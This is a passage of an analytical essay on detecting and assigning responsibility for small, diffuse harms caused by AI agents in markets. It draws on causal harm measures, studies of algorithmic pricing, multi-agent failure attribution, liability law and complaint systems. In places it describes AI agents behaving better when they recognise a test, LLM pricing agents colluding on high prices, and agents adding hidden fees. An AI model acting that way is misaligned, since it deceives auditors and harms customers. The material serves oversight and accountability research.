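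Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments. An observer knows how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at the healthier level. They describe two internal models of the world that the system might have. Both fit everything the observer has seen, but they imply opposite choices for the new patients.

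| | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients observed so far, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The models differ about patients who would not have had the healthier blood pressure without the drug. Nobody has seen how the treatments work for these patients once the drug has changed their blood pressure, so we can't tell from the observations which model the system uses.

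Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition for when an observer can rule out a choice. In the simplest case, suppose that a circumstance arises naturally in a share π of the observed cases, whichever treatment the system chooses, and that B succeeds more often than A there by a margin g. If someone now imposes that circumstance on every case, the observer can rule out A only if

π g > 1 − π

The right-hand side is the share of cases never observed in that circumstance, all of which might favour A. In the medical example, 40 per cent of patients naturally have the healthier blood pressure, and B's success rate among them is 50 percentage points higher. The left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. With the same margin, more than two thirds of patients would need to have the healthier blood pressure naturally for the observer to rule one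 out.

A wholesaler's agent could be unpredictable for the same reason. An auditor who watched it when 40 per cent of its buyers were in a hurry might not be able to predict how it would act if a shortage made all of them hurry.

A staged deal partly solves this, because the auditor can create the circumstance instead of waiting for it. The auditor could give every test buyer an urgent deadline and see what the agent does. But the number of deals needed rises quickly with the number of circumstances. Ten features that can each be present or absent, such as urgency or a shortage, combine in 1,024 ways, and testing each combination with 50 deals would take 51,200 deals. That may be practical in a simulation but not when the auditor has to buy real cups. The auditor would also have to repeat the tests whenever the wholesaler replaced the underlying model or changed its instructions.

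Any deal an auditor stages is a test, and an AI agent may recognise this and behave better. The Athens passengers dealt with this problem by acting like ordinary customers and paying real fares. An auditor of AI agents could likewise hide test orders among real ones. At the café chain's usual order of $4,600, 50 matched pairs would cost $460,000 before the auditor resold any cups. Smaller orders would be cheaper, but the agent might treat small customers differently. Checking fees costs much less than checking quality, because the auditor can abandon the order once the full price appears. Secret testing also takes up honest sellers' time with customers who don't really need them.

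Alternatively, the auditor can apply the mechanical checks to real deals after they happen. This requires no prediction, and an agent gains nothing by behaving well only in tests. But the auditor needs the messages and invoices, which contain both sides' secrets, and the checks find misconduct only after it has harmed someone.

A program can also block some breaches before they take effect. In one of Liu's experiments, a program that checked binding steps stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it did not prevent an agent from revealing secrets, because it did not read the messages. The café chain could automatically reject any invoice that exceeded the quote. That would block the $3 pallet fee, but it would not stop a wholesaler from including the $3 in its quoted price.

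## Small harms spread over many people or caused by many agents

Checking an invoice is worthwhile when a buyer could lose a noticeable sum and a particular seller is at fault. Some losses are too small for any victim to pursue, even when there are many victims. In other cases, so many agents contribute to a loss that removing any one of them would not have prevented it. Making complaints easier to file helps with small losses, but it doesn't identify which of a hundred pricing agents raised the price of petrol.

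### Two cents from a million people

Suppose a payment agent takes two cents too much from each of a million customers and collects $20,000. Reporting the error would take a customer a few minutes, worth perhaps a dollar. Customers who notice it therefore have no financial reason to complain, even if a refund is certain. If the agent had taken $1,000 from each of 20 customers, it would have collected the same sum, but every victim would have had good reason to try to recover the money.

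Better detection doesn't solve this. Even if all million customers knew about the charge, the agent could raise it to 99 cents and collect $990,000, and a complaint would still be worth less than a dollar to each customer. Partner choice also fails, because a customer who walks an extra minute to another shop saves only two cents.

The customers as a group would gain from a complaint. If one report led to refunds for all one million customers, a dollar's worth of effort would recover $20,000, but the person who made the report would get two cents. A few people complain anyway because they are annoyed. If one customer in 10,000 does, that makes 100 reports, which are useful only if someone collects and connects them.

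The charge is also easier to detect in many people's bills than in one person's. Two cents is 0.5 per cent of the price of a $4 coffee. If prices vary by 10 per cent, one customer would need about 2,470 purchases to detect it, or nearly seven years of daily coffee. A million independent purchases would make it obvious, but even the slight correlation of 0.05 between purchases used earlier would hide it.

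Refunding the victims may not be sensible when each has lost very little. If an agent takes two cents from each of a million people and each refund costs ten cents to send, returning the $20,000 costs $100,000. A court or marketplace could instead take the gain from the company behind the agent. But if the authorities catch only one such scheme in ten, the penalty has to be more than $200,000 to make the scheme unprofitable on average.

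### When causes overlap

The haulage drivers who deliver the café chain's cups have a different problem. The wholesalers' AI agents book their unloading slots at a depot. Suppose the depot can unload five lorries an hour without a queue. If six or more arrive in the same hour, all the drivers wait unpaid.

Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the conduct in question (the "but-for" test). Suppose each agent books an arrival time for one lorry, and a queue forms when more than five lorries arrive in the same hour. If six agents book eight o'clock, each agent caused the queue under this test, because the drivers would not have waited if that agent had chosen another hour. If eleven agents book eight o'clock, ten lorries still arrive when any one agent moves its booking, so there is still a queue. Under the test, no agent caused the queue,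 although their bookings are the only reason for it.

The but-for test also fails when one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) discusses a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so by this test Alice did him no harm. A wholesaler could likewise excuse a hidden fee by pointing out that the next wholesaler would have charged it too.

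### Measuring harm against a default

Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action. If U measures how well off the affected person is, the harm is

h = E[ max(0, U_default − U_actual) ]

where E means the average over everything the investigator doesn't know. The formula counts only the cases in which the default would have been better, so gains in other cases can't cancel the harm.

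Two treatments with the same survival rate can differ in the harm they do. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, but only the second kills patients who would have survived untreated, and they make up 10 per cent of all patients.

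Survival rates alone therefore don't show how many patients a treatment harmed, and average prices have the same weakness. If a pricing agent charges half its customers $1 more than before and the other half $1 less, the average stays the same, even though the agent has harmed half its customers compared with the old price.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only an AI agent's behaviour can narrow down how much harm the agent expects to cause but can't determine it exactly. Their published bounds appear to contain an error, since they would put the share of patients harmed by either treatment between 30 and 50 per cent, although only 20 per cent of treated patients die. The standard bounds for this case are 0 to 20 per cent.

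In the case of the stolen golf clubs, Richens and colleagues separate the direct effect of Alice's theft from its effect on Eve. They keep Eve's behaviour as it was, with her stealing nothing, and ask whether Bob would have had his clubs if Alice had not stolen them. He would have, so Alice harmed him. The same method defeats the wholesaler's excuse about the next wholesaler.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default outcome instead of a default action. An action harms someone if the person ends up worse off than the default, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, an investigator may hold any other facts fixed as they really were, which again exposes Alice.

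The default determines whether an outcome counts as harm or only as a failure to help. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters can reasonably expect one, but only fails to benefit the waiter in European countries where tips are unusual. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows what people are disagreeing about. In the case of the cups at $49, people who disagree about whether the café chain lost anything would be disagreeing about whether the default price is $46, $50 or $60.

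### Where the accounts disagree

The choice between a default action and a default outcome matters when every seller in a market behaves badly. Suppose every wholesaler's agent charges $49 for cups that would cost $46 in a competitive market. If the default action is to charge what other sellers charge, no agent harmed anyone, but if the default outcome is a price of $46, every agent harmed its customers.

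Beckers and colleagues make a similar objection using a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. They argue that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, despite taking the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural comparison is with no treatment, and that this comparison does show harm. They could likewise make $46 the default action for the wholesalers. The two accounts can then agree, but only after someone has chosen the benchmark.

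Beckers and colleagues also disagree with Richens and colleagues about which facts an investigator may hold fixed. They object that Richens and colleagues let the investigator choose which causal paths to count, and so tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that if investigators hold any facts fixed, they will blame too many people. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy marksmen watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second marksman kills the soldier, who would have died either way. But if the investigator holds fixed that the first marksman never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him.

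Some actions do damage but also prevent something worse. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which alerts him and stops Eve from stealing $2. Richens and colleagues calculate a direct harm of $1 and a total harm of zero, and say that the right figure depends on the question. Beckers and colleagues define harm, then give a stricter definition that excludes cases where the alternative would have been even worse. A seller whose fee kept out a greedier rival could defend itself with either distinction.

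### Degrees of responsibility

Neither account grades the responsibility of several agents for one harm. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, do this by counting how much else would have to change before an agent's conduct made the difference. If k is the smallest number of changes needed, the agent's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

They illustrate this with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any supporter could have changed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each supporter has full responsibility. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five supporters would have to switch before a sixth could change the result, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is one sixth.

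The depot works the same way, since six bookings are enough to cause a queue. Applying all the tests to it gives different answers.

| Test | Six agents book | Eleven agents book |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Each caused the queue | None caused it |
| Richens and colleagues | Each harmed the drivers | None harmed them |
| Beckers and colleagues | Each harmed the drivers | Any six together harmed them, but none alone |
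| Chockler and Halpern | Each has responsibility 1 | Each has responsibility 1/6 |

In the calculation for Richens and colleagues, the investigator considers one agent at a time and takes a booking at another hour as the default. Whether the investigator holds the other ten bookings fixed makes no difference, because they cause a queue even without that agent's booking.

Degrees of responsibility are more useful here than concluding that nobody did anything, but they can't be used as shares of the damages because they don't add up to 1. The six agents' degrees add up to 6, and the eleven agents' to about 1.8. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure does not behave like a probability, although both range from 0 to 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility. The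 measure also creates an awkward incentive to involve more agents, because each agent becomes less responsible as others join in. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree is only 1/501.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given what it knew. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets is fully responsible for the death and the others not at all, but each has a degree of blame of one tenth. If a wholesaler's agent thought that six and eleven bookings were equally likely, its blame for the queue would be the average of 1 and 1/6, or about 0.58. They add that a court may care more about what someone should have known than about what they did know. Under that standard, an owner could not escape blame by never asking how its agent makes money.

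These definitions deliberately leave out an agent's intentions and available alternatives. A wholesaler whose customers could receive deliveries only at eight o'clock would have the same degree of responsibility as one that chose the hour carelessly.

### Petrol stations that price by algorithm

In petrol pricing, the losses are small and have many contributors. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, which began to use pricing software widely around 2017. The stations must report every price change to the authorities, so the economists had detailed price records but didn't know which stations used the software.

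The study inferred that a station had adopted pricing software from sudden, lasting changes in how it set prices. It classified a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures shifted at about the same time: how often the station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a nearby competitor. Because a station might adopt software in response to changes already happening in its local market, the study also used adoption by the rest of the station's brand to predict whether it would adopt. A head office's decision is less likely to depend on conditions in one neighbourhood.

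In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that adoption raised margins by about 9 per cent on average at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without them. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted and did not rise if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

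If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise would add about 2.2 cents, or $1.12 on a 50-litre tank. German petrol prices often move by more than that within a day, so no driver could notice the increase. The economists detected it by comparing many local markets where neither, one or both stations had adopted.

If margins rise only when both stations adopt pricing software, each adoption was necessary for the increase, just as each vote was in the 6–5 election. Both stations are then fully responsible for the same increase, and nothing in the data justifies assigning 60 per cent of it to one of them. The data also don't show that either station did anything wrong, since each may simply have bought software marketed as a way to set better prices. Because Assad and colleagues had to guess which stations adopted the software and when, their evidence is better suited to estimating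 an average effect than to accusing a particular station.

Language models can produce similar results without any training on the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two competing pricing agents built on GPT-4 in a simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and profits and wrote notes for its own later use. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Small, innocent-looking differences in their instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' notes suggested that fear of a price war contributed to the high prices.

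An investigator who read the instructions would find no order to fix prices. Firms may also coordinate unintentionally by using the same model. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents that shared a model made slightly correlated bids. If the café chain's wholesalers all use one model and their prices rise, the model's developer may have contributed as much as any wholesaler. An experimenter could test whether the shared model contributed by giving some agents a different one, but customers can't.

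### Finding the agent that made a team fail

Software developers face a smaller version of this problem when a team of AI agents fails at a task and they need to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could identify that agent. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 teams of agents trying to answer difficult research questions. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures. For each one, they looked for the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success, and named the agent that took that step. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels.

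A language model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 29 per cent for guessing, depending on the type of team. A model that read the log one step at a time was best at finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. The methods did better across many failures. In the one team with enough cases to compare, every method identified the agent that caused the most failures.

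Part of the difficulty came from the logs, which recorded what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from such logs. On 220 new failures that they collected with complete records, their best log-reading method found the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. When they removed the inputs and the description of the team, accuracy fell to about 54 and 17 per cent. Letting the investigator rerun parts of the task as well as read the complete records raised accuracy only to 66.7 and 33.3 per cent.

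The two datasets also define the culprit differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Zhang and colleagues hold the first agent responsible, because its mistake is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the task could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error. A marketplace that was supposed to screen out hidden fees could be the culprit under the second rule but not the first.

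More recent methods trace how an error spreads from agent to agent. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) start where the failure becomes visible and work backwards through which agent used whose information. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate sources of the error, and they use a language model to judge whether correcting each one would have saved the task. On the Who&When dataset, the method finds the exact faulty step more often than the previous best method, by 3.45 percentage points on one part and 4.40 on the other.

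That judgment is still a guess about a run that never happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone who only reads the log can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The investigator should instead rerun the agent from the same state, changing only the suspected cause. The café chain could do this to test the effect of a false message.

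Researchers can also be sure of a failure's cause by introducing the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, built by inserting a single error into successful runs and keeping the 12,326 cases in which the task then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that methods already solve almost all of the dataset's single-agent cases, so the multi-agent cases are the harder test. But real failures can have several causes, and correcting any one of them may be enough. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore gives credit for any diagnosis that leads to an effective repair, even if it doesn't identify the earliest cause.

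*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to handle steps that interact. Each participant's share is the average difference it makes across every order in which the participants could join. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to the whole, so each of the eleven agents at the depot would bear one eleventh. An investigator must work out what would have happened with many combinations of participants. The method's developers tested it only on artificial cases with known answers.

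All these teams work for one developer, who owns the logs and knows that the task failed. Competing wholesalers keep separate logs, have reasons to hide them and may dispute whether anyone suffered a loss. Even with shared logs and a known failure, Chen and colleagues' best methods identify the wrong agent about one time in three. That may be accurate enough to help a developer decide where to look first, but a marketplace would need better evidence before expelling anyone.

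### Liability without a known culprit

Courts have sometimes made companies pay without establishing which of them caused an injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a case about DES, a drug doctors had given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Judith Sindell, one of these daughters, couldn't find out which had supplied her mother.

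The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took. A company with 20 per cent of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million award, even though there was an 80 per cent chance that another company had made the drug. Over 1,000 similar cases, it would pay about as much as if the courts had identified the roughly 200 victims its drug had harmed.

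Dividing liability by market share works for DES because every company sold essentially the same dangerous product, so market share is a reasonable estimate of how much harm each caused. It would work less well for a hidden fee that only some wholesalers charge, since honest wholesalers would have to pay unless they could prove they hadn't charged it. In the petrol market, the price increase came from the way the stations' prices interacted, so market share would be a convenient way to divide the bill but wouldn't show how much harm each station caused. American courts have largely declined to extend the rule beyond DES.

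Competition law avoids dividing the loss among firms by making each member of a cartel liable for all of it. But liability generally requires an agreement or some other contact between the firms, and two pricing programs can keep prices high without either.

The European Union has made it easier to prove what caused an injury. Its new law on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

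If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, as it may with a complicated AI system, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes the defect or link, and the company can try to disprove it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

However, the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, as its preamble states. Victims can recover income lost because of an injury, for example, but not an overcharge. The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, so the café chain couldn't use the directive even if a defective agent destroyed its property.

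Drivers who pay two cents too much per litre, or customers who lose two cents on a bill, therefore get no help from the new presumptions and have to rely on contract, consumer or competition law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in claims based on someone's fault in using or supplying AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

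## Complaints and shared evidence pools

An evidence pool is a collection of reports or transaction data from many buyers, such as reviews or invoices. A customer who would never sue over two cents can still leave a bad review, which other buyers can read before they choose a seller. Several cafés could also combine their invoices and look for a pattern that none of them would see alone. The invoices would include overcharges that nobody noticed, which are missing from reviews because customers review only what they notice and choose to report.

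### Dissatisfied buyers who stay silent

*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) examines 51,062 sales of rare coins on eBay in 2002. Buyers commented on 68 per cent of the sales, and 99 per cent of their comments were positive. Yet the paper estimates that only 78.9 per cent of buyers were satisfied, while 20.4 per cent were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7 per cent very dissatisfied.

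These estimates imply about 10,400 mildly dissatisfied buyers, but buyers posted only 354 neutral or negative comments. Even if mildly dissatisfied buyers wrote all of them, more than 96 per cent of that group never criticised the seller publicly. Very dissatisfied buyers were more likely to speak up.

The estimates rely on buyers and sellers being able to rate each other. If only buyers could comment, a silent buyer might be unhappy or merely busy, and there would be no way to tell which from the data. Comments from both sides show whether their silences tend to coincide. Both sides stayed silent in 11.8 per cent of the sales, compared with about 7.3 per cent if they had done so independently. The excess is partly because people often return a comment they receive, so the model also uses the order in which the two sides commented. The estimates are the satisfaction and reporting rates that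 best reproduce the frequencies of all 25 combinations. They depend on the model's assumptions, including that traders never post a rating they know to be false.

Most of the unfavourable comments concerned obvious failures. In 88 of the 354 cases the coin never arrived, and in 148 the buyer was unhappy with its quality. Only 12 buyers complained about excessive shipping charges, the closest equivalent to the wholesaler's "pallet handling" fee.

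Dellarocas and Wood recommended that eBay show how many of a trader's deals had received no feedback. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, built a measure on this idea by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all its sales instead of by its ratings. If two sellers each make 1,000 sales and receive 700 and 400 ratings, 99 per cent of them positive, both score 99 per cent on the usual measure, but the first scores 69 per cent on the new one and the second 40 per cent. In an experiment on eBay, Nosko and Tadelis moved sellers with better scores on the new measure up the search results for some buyers. Those buyers were then more likely to return to the site and buy again, so missing feedback was useful information about sellers.

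### Why a subtle exploiter can have the better record

A count of complaints is misleading without the number of deals. Suppose one wholesaler has 30 complaints from 10,000 deals and another has 12 from 1,000. Their complaint rates are 0.3 and 1.2 per cent, so the wholesaler with fewer complaints gets them four times as often per deal. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a wholesaler with a rate of 0.3 per cent would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting 12 or more complaints in 1,000 deals.

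Dividing complaints by the number of deals doesn't help if customers fail to notice the harm. Suppose two wholesalers each fill 1,000 orders of 100 cartons, and the competitive price is $46 a carton. One is honest but clumsy and leaves a carton out of every fiftieth order, and half of the affected customers complain. The other fills every order correctly but adds a hidden 2 per cent to the price. One in 500 of its customers notices, and half of those complain.

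| | Clumsy wholesaler | Subtle exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who lose money | 20 | 1,000 |
| Total loss | $920 | $92,000 |
| Complaints | 10 | 1 |

The exploiter costs its customers a hundred times as much as the clumsy wholesaler does but receives a tenth of the complaints. Customers who relied on this record would leave the clumsy wholesaler for the exploiter. Counting deals that drew no feedback would not necessarily correct the ranking either, because a customer who doesn't know about the overcharge may leave a good review for the prompt delivery.

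There is evidence that biased ratings can still be informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl's *Learning from Online Ratings* (2024) fitted a model to eBay's own data and found that buyers could predict a seller's type with more than 95 per cent accuracy after 25 transactions. But the model assumes that buyers learn something about the seller's quality from the transaction and are then more likely to share it. It therefore applies better to a buyer who receives a coin in poor condition than to one who pays an excessive price that looks normal.

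If the café chain's purchasing agent filed a report after every order but included only its own verdict, the pool would still miss whatever the agent missed. Submitting the quote and the invoice would be more useful, because someone else could then compare them with thousands of others.

### The missing eighths on NASDAQ

Two economists discovered a costly practice on NASDAQ, an American stock market, in this way. Dealers there posted a price at which they would buy a share and a higher one at which they would sell it. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors. Dealers quoted most of the larger stocks in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could be as small as 12.5 cents.

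*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined quotes for 100 actively traded stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8, so the spread was at least 25 cents. An investor who bought and sold 200 shares at the quoted prices paid at least $50 because of the spread, compared with $25 if the spread had been one eighth.

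No investor could have recognised this from one trade, because about half of all prices would normally fall on even eighths. Comparing dealers would not have helped, since nearly all of them did the same thing. Christie and Schultz could detect a market-wide practice because they knew roughly how often odd eighths should occur. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that their study was believed to be the first to examine NASDAQ price data in such detail.

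The pattern alone did not establish why dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes. Christie and Schultz found that trading activity and other influences on spreads couldn't explain it, and raised the possibility of implicit collusion. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior finance scholars, doubted that NASDAQ dealers could sustain an effective collusive arrangement. Godek proposed an innocent explanation, preference trading, in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996). In preference trading, brokers send orders to a dealer they have chosen in advance. A dealer who offers a better price then attracts little extra business, so spreads can stay wide without any agreement.

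Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) describes how dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using many more odd eighths on 27 May, and spreads fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. This made ordinary costs a less likely explanation, because the cost of dealing in these stocks can't have halved overnight and preference trading did not suddenly end.

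Stocks that moved from NASDAQ to another exchange provided a further test. Trading costs fell immediately for stocks that dealers had quoted only in even eighths, but not for those they had quoted in both odd and even eighths. So the even-eighth stocks were not inherently more expensive to trade. The test is less useful against Godek's explanation, because moving to another exchange changes both how brokers route orders and who sets the prices.

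The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled much of the argument in 1996 with evidence that the economists did not have. Its staff spent more than 18 months reviewing thousands of hours of taped conversations, hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, testimony from traders and 18 million quote changes. They found that dealers followed a convention of quoting a stock only in even eighths when each dealer's own gap between buying and selling prices was 75 cents or more. Traders testified that senior colleagues had trained them to do this and that they considered it the professional way to trade.

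The investigators could also compare NASDAQ with Instinet, an anonymous system for brokers and institutions. The same dealers traded the same stocks there, but used odd eighths about as often as even ones. On one tape, a dealer refused to post an odd-eighth price on NASDAQ but offered to put the same price on Instinet. The SEC concluded that natural market forces had not produced the convention.

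The investigators still could not blame every dealer equally, because, as the SEC acknowledged, the evidence of participation varied from dealer to dealer. A complaint summarised in the Federal Register in August 1996 named 24 firms "and others". Investigators had used pooled prices to decide where to look, but the case against particular firms needed evidence of what their traders had said and done.

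A similar pool for paper cups could help wholesalers collude if it were public. In Green and Porter's model, a cartel suffers price wars because its members can't see whether a rival has produced more. A public list of recent invoices would let wholesalers spot a secret discount at once and punish the firm that gave it. The cafés would do better to keep the pool among buyers, or to publish only old prices and averages.

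### Retaliation, waiting and false reports

Even buyers who notice exploitation may not report it, sometimes because they fear retaliation. In Dellarocas and Wood's eBay data, sellers posted a negative comment in 31 of the 129 sales where the buyer had posted a negative one first, but in only 12 of the 14,640 sales where the buyer had posted a positive one first. Some of the 31 sellers may have had a legitimate grievance, since a deal can go wrong on both sides, but a buyer considering a complaint had reason to fear a negative comment in return. eBay later stopped sellers from retaliating in this way, and the quality of its marketplace improved.

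NASDAQ dealers who offered investors better prices sometimes faced harassment from other dealers. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) tested whether dealers quoted differently when others couldn't identify them. As they had predicted, prices at odd multiples of the smallest price step were more common in anonymous quotes than in quotes under a dealer's own name. The difference suggests that fear of identification can affect what people disclose, although these dealers were setting prices rather than making complaints.

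A café that accuses its wholesaler could likewise lose its credit or its place in the delivery schedule. Having an AI agent file the complaint would not protect the café, because the wholesaler can see whose agent it is. Even an anonymous report offers little protection if it mentions an order that only one café placed.

Waiting for someone else to complain first is often safer, because the first accuser has no support and bears the whole risk, while later ones can point to the earlier complaint. If every café reasons this way, nobody complains, and each may then take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

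A competing wholesaler gains if false complaints drive a seller's customers away, and software can easily write a thousand plausible ones. A shared evidence pool can demand proof of purchase, but a rival can get that by buying a $46 carton. Messages and invoices that the buyer's and seller's agents have both digitally signed would be harder to fake, and a rival could not use them to prove an overcharge that never happened. The seller may also try to get genuine complaints withdrawn, so it matters whether the seller can edit the record.

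### Reports that wait for a match

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed a way to help people who are afraid to be the first to make an accusation. A victim gives a complaint to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until a set number of others have accused the same person, then forwards all the complaints together. Their main application was sexual harassment at universities, where victims often fear that nobody will believe a single accusation.

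The escrow hides earlier complaints from each accuser. The first victim to complain therefore doesn't have to face the accused alone. Investigators also have less reason to suspect later accusers of copying, since those accusers couldn't have known about the earlier complaint. If two complaints independently describe the same unusual conduct, each makes the other more credible. This assumes the accusers did not secretly coordinate.

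Ayres and Unkovic also suggest "suspicion escrows" for people who are not sure that anything happened. These could suit a café that wonders about its pallet fee but would be embarrassed to accuse a wholesaler without proof. If another café had the same suspicion, the intermediary could ask both for their invoices and compare them before anyone made an accusation.

Matching reports may be weaker evidence when they come from AI agents, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same errors. Two of them can misread a legitimate invoice in the same way. The intermediary would have to know which model each agent used before treating their reports as independent.

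How well an escrow works depends on how many victims notice the harm. Suppose a wholesaler adds a hidden fee to the bills of 200 cafés, every café that notices deposits a report, and the escrow requires two reports.

| Share of cafés that notice | Chance that at least one notices | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2% |

When few cafés notice the exploitation, a match is nearly impossible and the escrow holds a single report indefinitely. Ayres and Unkovic recognise that some complaints will never be matched, so they would let victims complain directly even after depositing a report. They expect escrows to be most useful when victims underreport true allegations and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing. Subtle exploitation often doesn't meet the second condition, because hardly anyone may know about it even when there are many victims.

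A fixed threshold for matching reports is also unfair to large sellers. If 0.5 per cent of an honest wholesaler's customers wrongly report it for cheating, a wholesaler with 200 customers has a 26 per cent chance of receiving at least two reports, and one with 2,000 is almost certain to. The intermediary therefore needs to know how many customers each seller has and require more reports against those with more.

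### Hiding the informant in random inspections

An escrow protects an accuser by holding the complaint until someone else accuses the same party. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) looks for a way to protect someone who may be the only witness. In the paper's setting, an authority relies on an informant to decide when to act against a wrongdoer, who can threaten to punish likely informants. If the authority acts only after a report, its action proves that someone reported, so the wrongdoer can use threats to silence informants.

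Their solution is to make the authority's response less predictable, so that it sometimes acts without a report and sometimes ignores one. Suppose a marketplace inspects a wholesaler's cups 80 per cent of the time after a complaint and 20 per cent of the time without one. If the wholesaler thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular café has complained, an inspection raises that estimate only to 31 per cent. If the marketplace inspected only after complaints, an inspection would make the wholesaler certain that the café had complained.

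The protection depends on the ratio between the two inspection rates. If the marketplace starts with rates of 8 and 2 per cent, an inspection still raises the wholesaler's estimate to 31 per cent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore recommend first encouraging people to complain, then increasing enforcement without changing how much an intervention reveals. A marketplace could begin with a few inspections and add more once cafés saw that reporting was safe.

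The method's drawback is that, at the higher rates, the marketplace ignores one complaint in five and inspects many wholesalers that nobody has accused. Random inspections are easier to justify than random punishments, because an honest wholesaler loses only some time. The inspections that protect informants can also uncover thin cups that no customer noticed, which partly makes up for the weakness of complaints.

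### When requiring several accusations backfires

Wrongdoers can adapt to a rule that requires several reports. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) compares two ways of judging someone who faces more than one accusation. A judge can ask whether the person probably committed a specific offence, or whether they probably committed at least one offence.

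Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a defendant committed each of two independent offences, and the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 90 per cent. Neither charge would lead to a conviction on its own, but the chance that the defendant committed at least one of the offences is 96 per cent, so the judge would convict if she considered the charges together. Combining the charges this way seems sensible if the defendant's conduct and the quality of the evidence are fixed.

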